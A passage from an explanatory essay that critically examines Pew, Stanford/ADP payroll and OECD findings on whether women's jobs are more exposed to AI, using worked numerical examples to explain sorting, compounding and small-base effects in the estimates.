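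The 83% figure reflects both exposure to AI and difficulty changing jobs. Manning and Aguirre chose these 15 occupations because they combined high exposure with low adaptive capacity, meaning that the workers would struggle to move to another job. This excludes highly exposed workers with savings and transferable skills, many of whom are men. The figure therefore doesn't measure how exposed women's jobs are in general.

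Even without this filter, a short list of the most exposed jobs would tend to show a larger difference between women and men than an average over all jobs. Suppose a country has equal numbers of working women and men. Ten percent of the women and 2% of the men work in a handful of office jobs with an exposure score of 3, and everyone else has an average score of 1.5. Women then make up 10 out of every 12 workers in the top jobs, or 83%. But their average exposure is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.65, while men's is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 1.5 = 1.53. The averages differ by only 0.12 points because they include the 90% of women and 98% of men in other jobs, whom the list leaves out.

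The real figures follow the same pattern. Goldman and colleagues counted 6 million women in their 15 occupations, fewer than one in ten working women, and women made up 83% of the workers in those occupations. Pew's most exposed quarter of occupations included 14.6 million women, who made up 53% of its workers. Part of that difference in share comes from the different scores and from the adaptive capacity filter, but including more occupations would have raised the share of men anyway.

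Counting occupations instead of people adds another distortion. Secretaries, receptionists, bookkeepers, payroll clerks, accounting clerks and human resources clerks all have separate places in the Australian top 20. If the statisticians had put all the clerks in one category, fewer than 15 of the top 20 might have been mostly female. The label "mostly female" also doesn't show how large the majority is, and only five of the 15 occupations were at least 80% women.

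Women's Agenda's *AI could unwind our women’s workforce participation rate* avoids some of this by giving the percentage of women in each of the ten biggest occupations in Australia's most exposed fifth. The figures range from 95% for receptionists to 17% for software and applications programmers. Seven of the ten occupations have a female majority, though accountants barely do, at 52%. The simple average of the ten is 61%, a clear majority but much less dramatic than 15 out of 20.

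A short list can also make men look more exposed, because it counts only the jobs at the top. In the four-occupation example, a list of the single most exposed job would contain only software developers, three-quarters of whom are men, even though women's average exposure is higher. The OECD found something similar in real data. Women held under 35% of jobs among IT professionals, chief executives, and science and engineering professionals, all at the very top of its ranking. The Australian ranking measured automation, which tends to put clerks at the top. A ranking that also fully counts work that AI helps with can put scientists and executives above them.

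### When men's jobs are more exposed

The OECD found that women and men had roughly equal exposure overall, which seems to conflict with the ILO's finding. The difference is probably because the OECD used a broader score, which measured how far AI's abilities overlapped with the abilities each occupation needs. On that score, men cluster at both ends, with engineers and executives at the top and builders and drivers near the bottom. Many women are in between, in clerical and teaching jobs that are highly exposed but not the most exposed. Men's high and low scores roughly cancel out, so their average is close to women's.

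The choice of technology matters too, which is why Cerquitelli could find mostly female occupations more exposed to language models and mostly male ones more exposed to AI innovation in general. An example shows how both can be true, using the shares of women and men from the four-occupation table but new scores (also invented) for a wider range of AI. If secretaries score 1.8, home health aides 1.0, construction laborers 1.5 and software developers 3.0, women's average falls from 1.71 to 1.57 and men's rises from 1.49 to 1.93.

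Cerquitelli also suggests that women in low-paid, mostly female jobs may face more of the kinds of AI that automate tasks, hold down wages and limit careers. This claim is weaker than the one about exposure because it relies on combining the exposure results with other people's research.

Including robots changes the answer even more, because occupations with fewer women tend to be more exposed to them. *How exposed is work to robotics* (2026) scored occupations on how much of their work robots could affect, with zero as the average. Occupations with the fewest women averaged 1.11, and those with the most women averaged −0.48. The correlation between robot exposure and the share of women was −0.55, which is fairly strong for data of this kind. Fewer workers were in industries highly exposed to robots (18%) than in industries highly exposed to AI (43%).

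Pew excluded robots from its 2023 study, and noted that industrial robots were more of a concern for younger men and for workers without a high school diploma. The OECD found that men were more likely than women to hold jobs at high risk of automation when it counted all technologies, not just AI. So the claim that women's jobs are more exposed applies to chatbots and other tools built on language models. Truck drivers rank low on exposure because a chatbot can't drive a truck, but their jobs could still be at risk if a different kind of AI can.

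## How Pew estimated employment growth, and what it found

To measure whether the jobs women and men hold are growing, Pew needed counts of workers from before and after ChatGPT's release. Exposure scores and occupational sorting describe only which jobs each group holds.

### From survey answers to growth rates

The counts come from the CPS basic monthly files. Smith compares 2017–19 with January 2023 to June 2026, leaving out 2020–22. Pooling several years of interviews helps because a single month's sample may include only a few male receptionists or female carpenters. The earlier period lasts 36 months and the later one 42, so it makes sense to compare the average number of people at work per month.

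The occupation categories also have to match across years. In January 2020 the CPS adopted a new list of occupations, which split secretaries and administrative assistants into four occupations. To compare employment before and after that change, analysts have to combine the four or divide the older count among them.

The next step was to calculate each sex's growth within each occupation. The figures below are for an invented occupation, insurance clerk.

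| | 2017–19 | 2023–26 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100,000 | 102,000 | +2% |
| Men | 100,000 | 112,000 | +12% |

The within-occupation gap here is 10 percentage points in men's favor. Women's share of the job has dropped from 50% to about 48%, even though 2,000 more women now have it. *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* points out that Pew's result is about the number of people in work, not their share of the occupation. A falling share can sound like women lost jobs when men just gained more.

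Comparing men and women in the same occupation also controls for anything that affects both equally. If insurers had moved a tenth of these jobs abroad and men and women had lost them at the same rate, both growth figures would be lower, but men's employment would still have grown by about 10% relative to women's.

Finally, Pew estimated how growth changes with exposure. You can picture a chart with a dot for each of the 480 occupations, placed further right for more exposure and higher for more growth in men's employment. The slope of the best-fitting line shows how much more men's employment grew, on average, in an occupation that scores one point higher on exposure. A second line shows this for women. If the lines spread apart toward the right, the gap between men's and women's growth widens with exposure.

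The result is usually worded as men's employment growing 6.3% "for each one-point increase" in exposure. This is a comparison between different occupations, each of which has a single score. Men's employment grew about 6% more in a job scoring 2.5 than in one scoring 1.5. The wording doesn't mean that jobs became more exposed over time, or that men's employment as a whole grew by 6.3%.

The midpoints of the two periods are July 2018 and October 2024, a little over six years apart. ChatGPT came out almost four and a half years into that interval, so about 70% of the time in which a gap could have opened had passed before most people had used a chatbot.

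Pew also counted people, not hours or pay. The CPS counts anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week as employed, so a receptionist whose employer cut her hours from 40 to 15 still counts as employed. If AI led employers to cut women's hours without letting them go, this count would not show it.

### Weighting, controls and significance

An estimate like Pew's depends on how much weight each occupation gets. If all 480 count equally, an occupation with 5,000 workers affects the line as much as one with 3 million, and the result describes the typical occupation. If larger occupations count for more, the result describes something closer to the typical worker. Smith's chart doesn't show which weighting its lines use.

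Pew used federal employment estimates for May 2023, according to the FingerLakes1.com report. It probably used them to give larger jobs more weight when merging O\*NET's occupations, as it did in its older study. Such weighting affects an occupation's exposure score, not how much the occupation counts when fitting the line.

The within-occupation comparison can't account for differences between men and women in the same job. If female bank tellers were older than male ones, for example, more of them would have retired by 2026, and a gap would open even if banks hadn't changed whom they hired. To rule this out, you'd have to compare men and women of the same age. The OECD adjusted its 2012–22 comparison for other factors, including exposure to other technologies and how easily employers could move the work abroad.

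Chance is another problem, because the CPS interviews only a sample of households. Splitting 480 occupations by sex gives 960 groups. Splitting those by three levels of education gives 2,880, and some will contain very few people, such as male receptionists who left school at 18. The estimates by education are the most striking, but they are based on fewer people per group than the overall estimates.

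Pew found no statistically significant relationship between exposure and employment growth for either men or women with bachelor's degrees. A relationship may still exist, but chance alone could plausibly explain what Pew found. Adkins gives the other estimates without margins of error, so Axios readers can't tell whether a 9.5% decline could easily have been 5% or 14%.

It would also help to know whether the difference between the men's and women's slopes is statistically significant. Even if the slope is significant for men and not for women, the difference between the two may not be significant.

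A good check on this result is to run the same comparison on two periods before ChatGPT, such as 2011–13 and 2017–19. If men's employment was already growing faster than women's in the more exposed occupations, the later gap could simply continue an old trend. If the two were growing at the same rate, something must have changed after 2019, though not necessarily AI.

### The overall result

The table shows where Pew's fitted lines begin and end. The per-point figure for both sexes together is reconstructed from the two ends of the combined line.

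| | Growth at score 0 | Growth at score 3.5 | Difference per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −4.9% | +17.8% | +6.3% |
| Women | −0.1% | +0.5% | +0.2% |
| Both | −2.55% | +9.3% | About +3.3% |

Across the whole range of exposure, women's fitted growth changes by less than one percentage point, while men's changes by almost 23. The gap therefore widens almost entirely because men's employment grew faster in more exposed occupations. Pew's headline, about men experiencing more job growth, describes this well. Someone who saw only the Axios headline would probably expect women's growth to fall steeply as exposure rises.

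Women's employment growth was 4.8 points higher than men's at the lowest level of AI exposure, but 17.3 points lower at the highest. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, research on payroll records found that women's growth lagged men's at every level of exposure, Fortune reported.

Pew's published numbers also give some clues about its method. What follows is a reconstruction from those numbers, not something Pew states. If each point of exposure simply added 6.3 percentage points to men's growth, the line would end at −4.9 + (3.5 × 6.3), or about +17.2%. The published figure is +17.8%, which is what you get if growth compounds, like interest:

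0.951 × 1.063^3.5 ≈ 1.178

Here 0.951 is men's employment at an exposure score of 0 as a fraction of its earlier level (a drop of 4.9%), and each additional point multiplies that fraction by 1.063. The same calculation for women gives 0.999 × 1.002^3.5 ≈ 1.006, or +0.6%, which matches the published +0.5% apart from rounding.

Compounding suggests that Pew used logarithms or a similar method that treats growth as multiplication. This is good practice when some of the counts are small, because averaging percentage changes can make sampling noise look like growth. For example, the number of men in an occupation might stay the same while the survey happens to find five of them in one period and 15 in the other. If it finds five first, men's employment seems to grow by 200%. If it finds 15 first, it seems to fall by 67%. The average of the two is growth of about 67%. When growth is treated as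 multiplication, tripling and falling to a third cancel out, so the average change is correctly zero.

The same formula gives the growth that Pew's fitted lines imply for particular jobs. Actual employment in any one of these jobs may have changed very differently.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Men's fitted growth | Women's fitted growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction laborers | 0.70 | −0.7% | 0.0% |
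| Carpenters | 0.80 | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| Home health aides | 1.14 | +2.0% | +0.1% |
| Bank tellers | 1.64 | +5.1% | +0.2% |
| Accountants and auditors | 3.09 | +14.9% | +0.4% |
| Financial managers | 3.20 | +15.7% | +0.4% |

The two lines cross at a score of about 0.8, roughly where carpenters are. Women have the advantage only below that score, in a narrow band of very physical jobs, and men have it over the remaining three-quarters of the scale. The gap is only about five points for a job like bank teller, in the lower middle of the scale, and reaches 15 points only among jobs like financial manager, which usually require a degree.

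Even at the top, growth of 17.8% over a little more than six years is about 2.7% a year. That's healthy but not spectacular.

The line for both sexes supports Pew's statement that employment in the most exposed occupations grew overall. But it lies almost exactly halfway between the men's and women's lines at both ends. Men do most of the work in construction and similar jobs near the bottom of the scale, so a simple count of all workers there should be closer to the men's figure. The combined line probably gives the two sexes about equal weight. If so, +9.3% is a reasonable sign that the most exposed occupations grew, but it doesn't measure how many jobs they added.

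### Results by education

The gap is much larger among workers without a bachelor's degree. "Some college" includes people with a two-year associate degree and people who attended college without finishing.

| Education | Men, per extra point | Women, per extra point | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% | 18.3 |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% | 9.6 |
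| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% | 0.1 |
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% | 6.1 |

For women without degrees, the line does slope steeply downward. The gap grows by about 18 points for each point of exposure among people with a high school diploma or less, but hardly grows among people with degrees.

The slopes don't show how many women lost jobs, because a slope describes only how growth differs between more and less exposed occupations. To work out whether employment fell, you also need to know how much it grew at score 0. If employment among women with a high school diploma or less was unchanged at score 0, a slope of −9.5% means it fell by 9.5% at score 1 and by 18% at score 2. If it grew by 20% at score 0, the same slope means it grew by about 9% at score 1 and fell by only 2% at score 2.

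Adkins writes that women without four-year degrees "are losing ground" in more exposed jobs. That's right relative to men with similar schooling and to women in less exposed jobs. But the slopes Adkins reports can't show whether the number of women without four-year degrees in more exposed jobs has fallen since 2017–19.

These lines are also less reliable at the top of the scale, where few people without degrees work. Extending the slope for women with a high school diploma or less to 3.5 would put their employment growth about 29% below its level at score 0, on the compounding scale, but that figure would mostly be guesswork because jobs like financial manager employ so few of these women. The estimate is more useful for comparing jobs in the lower and middle parts of the scale.

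### Why the overall figure isn't an average

The women's estimates seem inconsistent. The figure for all women is slightly positive, but the figures for the three education groups are −9.5%, −6% and +0.7%, and an ordinary average of those would be clearly negative.

This can happen without any mistake if the number of graduates is rising and graduates tend to work in exposed jobs. The table illustrates this with two invented occupations whose exposure differs by one point.

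| | Less exposed job | More exposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Women without degrees | 90 → 90 (0%) | 50 → 45 (−10%) |
| Women with degrees | 10 → 12 (+20%) | 50 → 60 (+20%) |
| All women | 100 → 102 (+2%) | 100 → 105 (+5%) |

Among women without degrees, employment growth is 10 points lower in the more exposed job. Among graduates, it is the same in both jobs. But among all women, growth is three points higher in the more exposed job, because graduates, the faster-growing group, make up half of its workers and only a tenth of the workers in the other job.

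Pew's overall estimate for women is almost flat, at +0.2%, but exposure could still have made a difference to some of them, because a growing number of graduates can offset a decline among women without degrees. The −9.5% figure describes one group of women, so using it as evidence about women in general would be misleading. I think that mistake is more common than taking the overall estimate to mean that exposure affected no women.

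The overall gap has the same problem, because the mix of graduates and non-graduates may have changed differently for men and women. The 6.1-point difference for all workers is therefore not just an average of the 18.3, 9.6 and 0.1 in the rows above it.

### How many men gained

Relatively few men without degrees work in highly exposed jobs, as Adkins notes, so Pew's large estimates for this group don't necessarily mean that many more of them are in work. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 working men without degrees, 900 drive trucks or work on building sites and 100 work in offices. Over six years, the number in offices grows by 20%, while the number in the other jobs falls by 3%. Men's employment growth rises steeply with exposure, as in Pew's results, but the offices have added 20 men and the other jobs have lost 27, so seven fewer men without degrees are in work.

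The decline for women without degrees (−9.5%) is similar in size to the increase for men without degrees (+8.8%), but it affects a larger share of the group. These women more often have office jobs, so the decline is in occupations that employ many of them, while the increase for men is in occupations that employ few men without degrees.

### Growth from a small base

The same number of new jobs also produces a higher percentage growth for whichever group starts out smaller. If an office occupation with 10 men and 90 women added five of each, men's employment would grow by 50% and women's by 5.6%, a gap of more than 44 percentage points. Women would still hold 95 of the 110 jobs.

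One occupation like this wouldn't affect Pew's result much. But if women hold most of the exposed jobs and men hold most of the others, the distortion is systematic. The next table includes a building trade with the opposite gender mix that also gains five men and five women.

| | Building trade (score 0.6) | Office job (score 2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 90 → 95 (+5.6%) | 10 → 15 (+50%) |
| Women | 10 → 15 (+50%) | 90 → 95 (+5.6%) |

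Men's growth rises steeply with exposure and women's falls steeply, with women ahead at the bottom of the scale and men ahead at the top. This looks a lot like what Pew found for workers without degrees, yet in this example each sex gained exactly 10 jobs and AI had no effect. Hiring men and women in equal numbers can produce this pattern when each occupation previously hired mostly one or the other for years.

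Compounding doesn't fix this. It stops random survey errors from looking like growth, but the five extra men in the office are real, and 15 is still 50% more than 10. Giving larger occupations more weight doesn't fix it either, because each percentage would still depend on how many men or women the occupation started with.

The small-base problem should be worst among workers without degrees, because their jobs are the most divided by sex. Among graduates, some highly exposed jobs, such as software developer, are mostly male, so small bases would inflate women's growth rates in those jobs and men's in others. This fits Pew's finding of a large gap among workers without degrees and almost none among graduates. Small bases could account for part of the gap, but this pattern doesn't show that they caused it.

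The simplest way to find out would be to look at how many jobs men and women gained or lost at each level of exposure, alongside the percentages. A small base can make men's percentage growth look much larger than women's, but it can't turn an increase in the number of women into a decrease. If far fewer women without degrees work as receptionists and customer service representatives than in 2017–19, the losses are real, however few men held those jobs at the start.

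## What payroll records show about young women and men

Payroll companies process the wages of millions of people every month, so their records can show changes in employment sooner and in more detail than household surveys can. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and the research arm of ADP, the largest US payroll company, use such records for the Canaries Dashboard, a monthly tracker of employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In July 2026 they published separate results for women and men for the first time.

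The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because gas affected the birds first. The dashboard's canaries are mostly workers aged 22 to 25, whose jobs AI might affect before those of more experienced colleagues.

### How the dashboard works

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ over 26 million people in the US. The dashboard covers a balanced panel of about 25,000 of these firms, meaning only firms with ADP records throughout a five-year window. Without this rule, a firm's switch to ADP would look like a burst of hiring, and its departure would look like mass layoffs. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the panel firms employed 4.6 million people whose occupations the researchers could identify, over 730 occupations in all.

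The researchers sort these occupations into exposure quintiles, using the scores that Eloundou and colleagues published. Each quintile contains a fifth of the occupations, but in November 2022 the most exposed quintile had 38.3% of the panel's workers and the least exposed had 6.4%. The researchers track how employment in each quintile has changed since that month.

In the latest release, from October 21, 2026, overall employment had grown in all five exposure quintiles since ChatGPT came out. Growth was slowest in the two most exposed quintiles, but the differences were modest. They were much larger among 22- to 25-year-olds, whose employment fell in the two most exposed quintiles and grew in the other three. Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's monthly summary of the results, that this age group's employment in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier,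 the 34th consecutive month of decline.

The panel isn't representative of the US economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used a similar panel in their August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, compared it with official statistics. It has too many large firms and too much manufacturing and wholesale trade, and too few shops, hotels and restaurants. Very few of its firms have fewer than 10 employees.

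The paper's panel also includes only firms that survived, which probably makes it overstate employment growth. Employment in the panel grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% in official figures. The panel leaves out new firms too, so if a young woman leaves a bank in the panel for a start-up, the data show only the bank's loss.

### Results for women and men aged 22 to 25

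The October release repeats the figures by sex that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published in July. Among workers aged 22 to 25, 43.8% of women and 32.4% of men were in the most exposed quintile. Another 21.2% of women and 18.1% of men were in the second most exposed. This supports the claim that women's jobs are more exposed to AI, at least for young workers at these firms.

The table shows how employment changed at the two ends of the exposure ranking. The gap in the last column is the men's figure minus the women's.

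| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Women | Men | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quintile, change per year since November 2022 | −4.5% | −2.5% | 2.0 |
| Least exposed quintile, change per year since November 2022 | +1.3% | +2.7% | 1.4 |
| Most exposed quintile, past year | −5.4% | −3.1% | 2.3 |
| Least exposed quintile, past year | −3.6% | +1.1% | 4.7 |

Women did worse than men in every row. Since November 2022, the gap has been 0.6 points a year wider in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, which weakly supports the growth claim. But over the past year, the gap was twice as wide in the least exposed jobs as in the most exposed.

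The past-year figure for the least exposed jobs is probably not very reliable, though, because so few young women in the panel hold them. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the panel in November 2022, or about 340,000 people. If 6.4% of them had the least exposed jobs, as in the panel as a whole, that would be about 22,000 people. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reported that employment in this group was flat over the year to June 2026. Women must have been only about a quarter of the group, or roughly 5,000 people, for a 3.6% fall among them to cancel out a 1.1% rise among men.

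A 3.6% fall would then be about 200 jobs. The women in this quintile most often work as housekeepers, freight and stock movers, and packaging machine operators, so cuts at a few hotel chains or packing plants could account for the whole decline. The figures since November 2022 are a better guide because they cover more than three years.

### How much of the gap comes from sorting

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that young women hold more of the exposed jobs than young men and also do worse than them in equally exposed ones. It concluded that the differences related to AI come mainly from young women and men working in different occupations, though it found some evidence that the gap between them is slightly larger in more exposed occupations.

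The published figures allow a rough check. Between November 2022 and June 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. Suppose these rates had been the same for women and men. Since 65.0% of the women and 50.5% of the men started in the two most exposed quintiles, their overall employment would have changed by:

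women: 0.650 × (−11%) + 0.350 × (+10%) ≈ −3.6%

men: 0.505 × (−11%) + 0.495 × (+10%) ≈ −0.6%

Sorting alone would therefore put young women about 3 points behind young men.

The gaps between women and men are bigger within quintiles. Over the same 43 months, the yearly rates in the table add up to a fall of 15.2% for women and 8.7% for men in the most exposed quintile, a gap of 6.5 points. In the least exposed quintile, they add up to growth of 4.7% for women and 10.0% for men, a gap of 5.3 points.

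AI is unlikely to explain the 5.3-point gap, because that gap appears in jobs like cleaning and packing. The gap is 1.2 points wider in the most exposed jobs, which may be related to exposure. Sorting accounts for 3 points, much more than that, so the lab's conclusion holds up. But if the middle quintiles have similar gaps, sorting explains only about a third of young women's overall shortfall, and more than half of the shortfall has no obvious connection to AI.

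Press coverage blurred this distinction a little. In *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, an exclusive for Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) attributed most of the gap to the mix of occupations. That is right for the part related to AI but probably wrong for the gap as a whole. The article also said women were twice as likely as men to work in high-exposure jobs, but the shares are 43.8% for women and 32.4% for men, which makes women only about 1.35 times as likely. It was right about the main point, that women's slower growth shows up almost as much in the least exposed jobs as in the most exposed.

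The results for young workers closely resemble the Northtown scenario in which bookkeeping shrinks. Exposed jobs are disappearing for both sexes, and women lose more because they hold more of them. This would affect a 23-year-old woman looking for office work even if employers treated her exactly as they treat men.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms hired fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI, but young workers already in those jobs didn't become more likely to leave or lose them. Their paper doesn't report hiring separately for women and men.

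### Whether the same is true nationally

In a short section on gender in the August paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and that young women's employment has fallen more steeply on average than young men's. They think the steeper fall fits with women's concentration in exposed jobs that are shrinking. They also warn that the averages may not match national statistics, because exposed occupations are overrepresented in the panel, especially among women.

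They checked this against the CPS and the American Community Survey (ACS), a much larger survey that the Census Bureau runs every year. The table shows the share of 22- to 25-year-olds who worked in the two most exposed quintiles in 2022.

| Source | Women | Men | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP panel | 65.8% | 50.8% | 15.0 |
| CPS | 37.8% | 31.4% | 6.4 |
| ACS | 41.4% | 34.0% | 7.4 |

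Young women are more exposed than young men in all three sources, but the difference in the national surveys is about half as large as in the payroll records. If the earlier calculation uses the CPS shares, the gap due to sorting is 1.3 points instead of 3.

Even that assumes that exposed jobs shrank as much nationally as they did in the ADP panel, and they probably didn't. In the ADP data, young workers' employment grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed from 2022 to 2024. In the ACS, the difference was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

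The ADP and ACS data agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show young workers' employment growing over 20 points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where employment in the most exposed jobs grew 7.4 points less in the ADP data but 24.5 points more in the ACS. Some of this disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 ACS, since a simple count of respondents gives 11.2 points.

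This disagreement matters for women because so many of them work in schools and hospitals, which employed 24% of young workers in the ACS but only 16% in the ADP panel. The panel may therefore be missing many young women whose exposed jobs, such as hospital receptionist, are holding up fairly well.

Women's lag in the least exposed jobs could also be specific to the panel. The researchers told Lichtenberg that the gaps between women and men were a feature of their broader sample. Across all ages, the number of US payroll jobs held by women grew by 298,000 between February 2025 and February 2026, while the number held by men fell by 142,000, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Young women could still have fallen behind young men during that year, but it would be odd for them to lag in every kind of job when women overall were gaining on men.

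### Whether the results contradict Pew

Pew found that the gap between men's and women's growth was wider in more exposed jobs, while in the payroll records it is roughly the same at every level of exposure. On Pew's fitted lines, the gap widens by about 14 points between a job with an exposure score of 0.8, such as carpenter, and one with a score of 3.0, slightly below accountant. In the payroll records, it widens by 1.2 points between the least and most exposed quintiles. The payroll figures cover a shorter period, but that isn't nearly enough to explain the difference.

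Pew's analysis and the payroll records differ even more for men. Pew found that men's employment grew fastest in the most exposed occupations, but in the payroll records, young men's employment shrank in the most exposed quintile and grew in the least exposed.

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design, so these results can both be correct.

| | Pew | Payroll results by sex |
|---|---|---|
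| Age | All ages | 22 to 25 |
| Starting point | Average for 2017–19 | November 2022 |
| End point | Average for January 2023 to June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Data | Household survey (CPS) | ADP payroll records |
| Exposure | Pew's own score | Eloundou ratings |
| Education | Three levels | No breakdown |
| Women and men compared within | The same occupation | The same exposure quintile |

Age explains a good part of the conflict between the findings on men. Only 7.4% of the workers in the ADP panel were 22 to 25, so growth among older men can easily outweigh a decline among younger ones in a count of all ages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%. If 7% of the men in an occupation were under 26 and their numbers fell by 9%, while the number of older men grew by 10%, the total number of men would still rise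 by nearly 9%.

But age can't fully explain why Pew's line for men slopes upward. Older workers' employment grew about as much in more exposed jobs as in less exposed ones, so including them should produce a roughly flat line.

The starting point could explain some of the remaining difference. Most of the period Pew studied came before November 2022, so if men pulled ahead in exposed jobs between 2019 and 2022, the change would appear in Pew's figures but not in the dashboard's. For young workers of both sexes together, the starting point seems to make little difference. The paper shows that exposed jobs gained ground early in the pandemic and then lost it, returning to about their 2018–19 position by November 2022. It doesn't show whether the gap between women and men also returned to its earlier level.

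Education may be the most important difference between Pew's data and the payroll records. Among graduates, Pew's gap hardly widened with exposure, and the payroll records show a similar pattern for young workers. The payroll panel covers large firms with many accountants, software developers and human resources specialists, so it probably includes many graduates, though the results by sex don't show how many. If so, the payroll records mostly agree with Pew about graduates and provide little evidence about the women without degrees for whom Pew found the steepest decline.

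Exposure may matter more for workers without degrees. In occupations with few graduates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed jobs lagged for workers up to age 30, and they suggest that experience may protect these workers less. This result also combines women and men.

Comparing women and men within a quintile also differs from comparing them within an occupation, because a quintile contains almost 150 occupations and women and men are spread unevenly among them. In the most exposed quintile, software developers and computer managers are among the five largest occupations for men, while accountants and human resources specialists are among the five largest for women. The gap within a quintile therefore partly reflects the different occupations women and men work in, a difference that Pew's method removes.

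When women and men in the same quintile work in different occupations, the quintile's figures can show a gap between them that doesn't exist within occupations, or hide one that does. The next table uses two invented occupations in the same quintile to show how this can hide a gap.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Claims clerk | 200 → 210 (+5%) | 100 → 110 (+10%) |
| Telemarketer | 100 → 90 (−10%) | 200 → 190 (−5%) |
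| Whole quintile | 300 → 300 (0%) | 300 → 300 (0%) |

Men did 5 points better than women in each occupation, but the quintile as a whole shows no gap because more women started in the occupation that grew. If something like this happened in the most exposed quintile, the payroll results could show no gap where Pew would find one.

The exposure measures also rank some important jobs differently. Pew puts bank tellers near the middle of its scale and financial managers near the top, while the dashboard puts tellers in its most exposed quintile and financial managers in the second most exposed. This could affect the results for women in office jobs, though the choice of measure probably isn't the main reason for the conflict. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other exposure measures, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 10 to 13% on all of them.

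The payroll records cover employees at established firms, and the paper's main results include only full-time staff. Pew also counts part-timers and the self-employed, so someone who moved from full-time to part-time work would drop out of the paper's main sample but stay in Pew's.

The CPS sample is also too small to reproduce the dashboard's results easily. In a typical month it includes only 30 to 63 customer service representatives aged 22 to 25, before any split by sex. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that estimates for groups like this often jump by 20% or more from month to month. Pew got steadier figures by pooling several years and all ages.

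### How to settle it

Age, education and the starting point are the most likely reasons for the different results, and researchers could test all three with existing data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a version of the ADP panel that goes back to January 2018. They could use it to compare women's and men's employment growth within each occupation, as Pew did, for both younger and older workers. To see whether education matters, they could separate occupations with many graduates from those with few, as they have done for both sexes combined.

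They would then need to calculate the gap twice, once from 2018–19 to November 2022 and once from then to June 2026. If men's lead in exposed jobs developed mainly in the earlier period, Pew's finding would be consistent with the dashboard, and most of the gap would predate ChatGPT. If it developed mainly in the later period among older workers in jobs that don't require degrees, Pew would have found something that a study of 22- to 25-year-olds couldn't.

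Pew could do a simpler test by moving its starting point to 2022 and changing nothing else. The smaller sample from a single year would make the estimates less precise, but a gap of 18 points per point of exposure among the least educated workers should still be detectable if it had opened since then.

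## Possible causes of the gap

Until someone works out when the gap opened, the best way to judge a possible cause is by how well it fits the pattern Pew found. The cause has to affect women more than men with the same job title, and that difference has to be larger in jobs more exposed to AI. This pattern has to appear among workers without degrees but hardly at all among graduates.

An explanation of the gap has to account for men's results as well as women's. Among people with a high school diploma or less, women's growth fell by 9.5% for each point of exposure, while men's rose by 8.8%. Nearly half of that gap therefore comes from men doing better in exposed jobs, but most explanations cover only why women did worse.

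### Automation of clerical and customer service work

The simplest explanation involving AI is that chatbots now do work that women without degrees used to do. A customer who resets a password with a chatbot doesn't need a representative, and a manager whose software schedules meetings needs less of a secretary's time.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the best evidence that this kind of replacement matters, at least for young workers. They used Anthropic's records of Claude use, which separate automation, such as having Claude reply to a complaint, from augmentation, such as asking it to check a draft.

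The researchers then looked at how employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 varied with each kind of use. The table shows the difference in growth, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation higher on each measure.

| Age | More automation | More augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26 to 30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 35 to 40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41 to 49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
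| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

The automation figures are statistically significant only for the two youngest groups. The augmentation figure is significant for people in their forties and borderline for those over 50. Later Claude data gave similar results for automation (−8.4 for the youngest group and −4.1 for the next). Overall Claude use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment once the researchers accounted for the kind of use. This pattern is some evidence that AI is a cause, because a general slump in office work wouldn't obviously be related to whether people hand tasks to a chatbot or work on them with it.

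But these figures combine women and men, and automation doesn't obviously produce a gap between them within an occupation. If a chatbot takes over a fifth of customer service representatives' work, employers would probably need fewer of both sexes.

AI could hurt women more by weakening hiring, which the Stanford team blames for young workers' losses in exposed jobs. Suppose an insurer employs 100 women and 100 men as claims clerks. Each year 20 women and 10 men leave, and the firm normally replaces each with someone of the same sex. Then it buys a chatbot and fills only half of each group's vacancies. A year later it has 90 women and 95 men, a gap of five percentage points, although it fired nobody and treated women and men alike. Weaker hiring would have this effect only if women leave these jobs more often than men, and the payroll results don't show whether they do.

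Women and men with the same job title may also do different work. One customer service representative might answer billing questions by phone while another works at the parts counter of a garage. A chatbot can take over much more of the first job. If women more often do the phone work, automation could create a gap within the occupation, and neither Pew's exposure score nor its employment counts would show why.

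Neither mechanism explains why the number of men would grow faster in more exposed jobs. Augmentation might explain a little of this, but its largest effect in the table is 2.4 points.

Company announcements add little evidence. The Irish Times' *Women at the sharp end as AI takes over administrative roles* (2026) reports that employers have cut back-office staff while investing in AI, and that the shipping group Maersk announced 1,000 administrative job cuts worldwide. But a company can invest in AI and cut costs in the same year without one causing the other. Maersk's cuts are also very small compared with the more than three million secretaries in the US.

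### Differences in who uses AI

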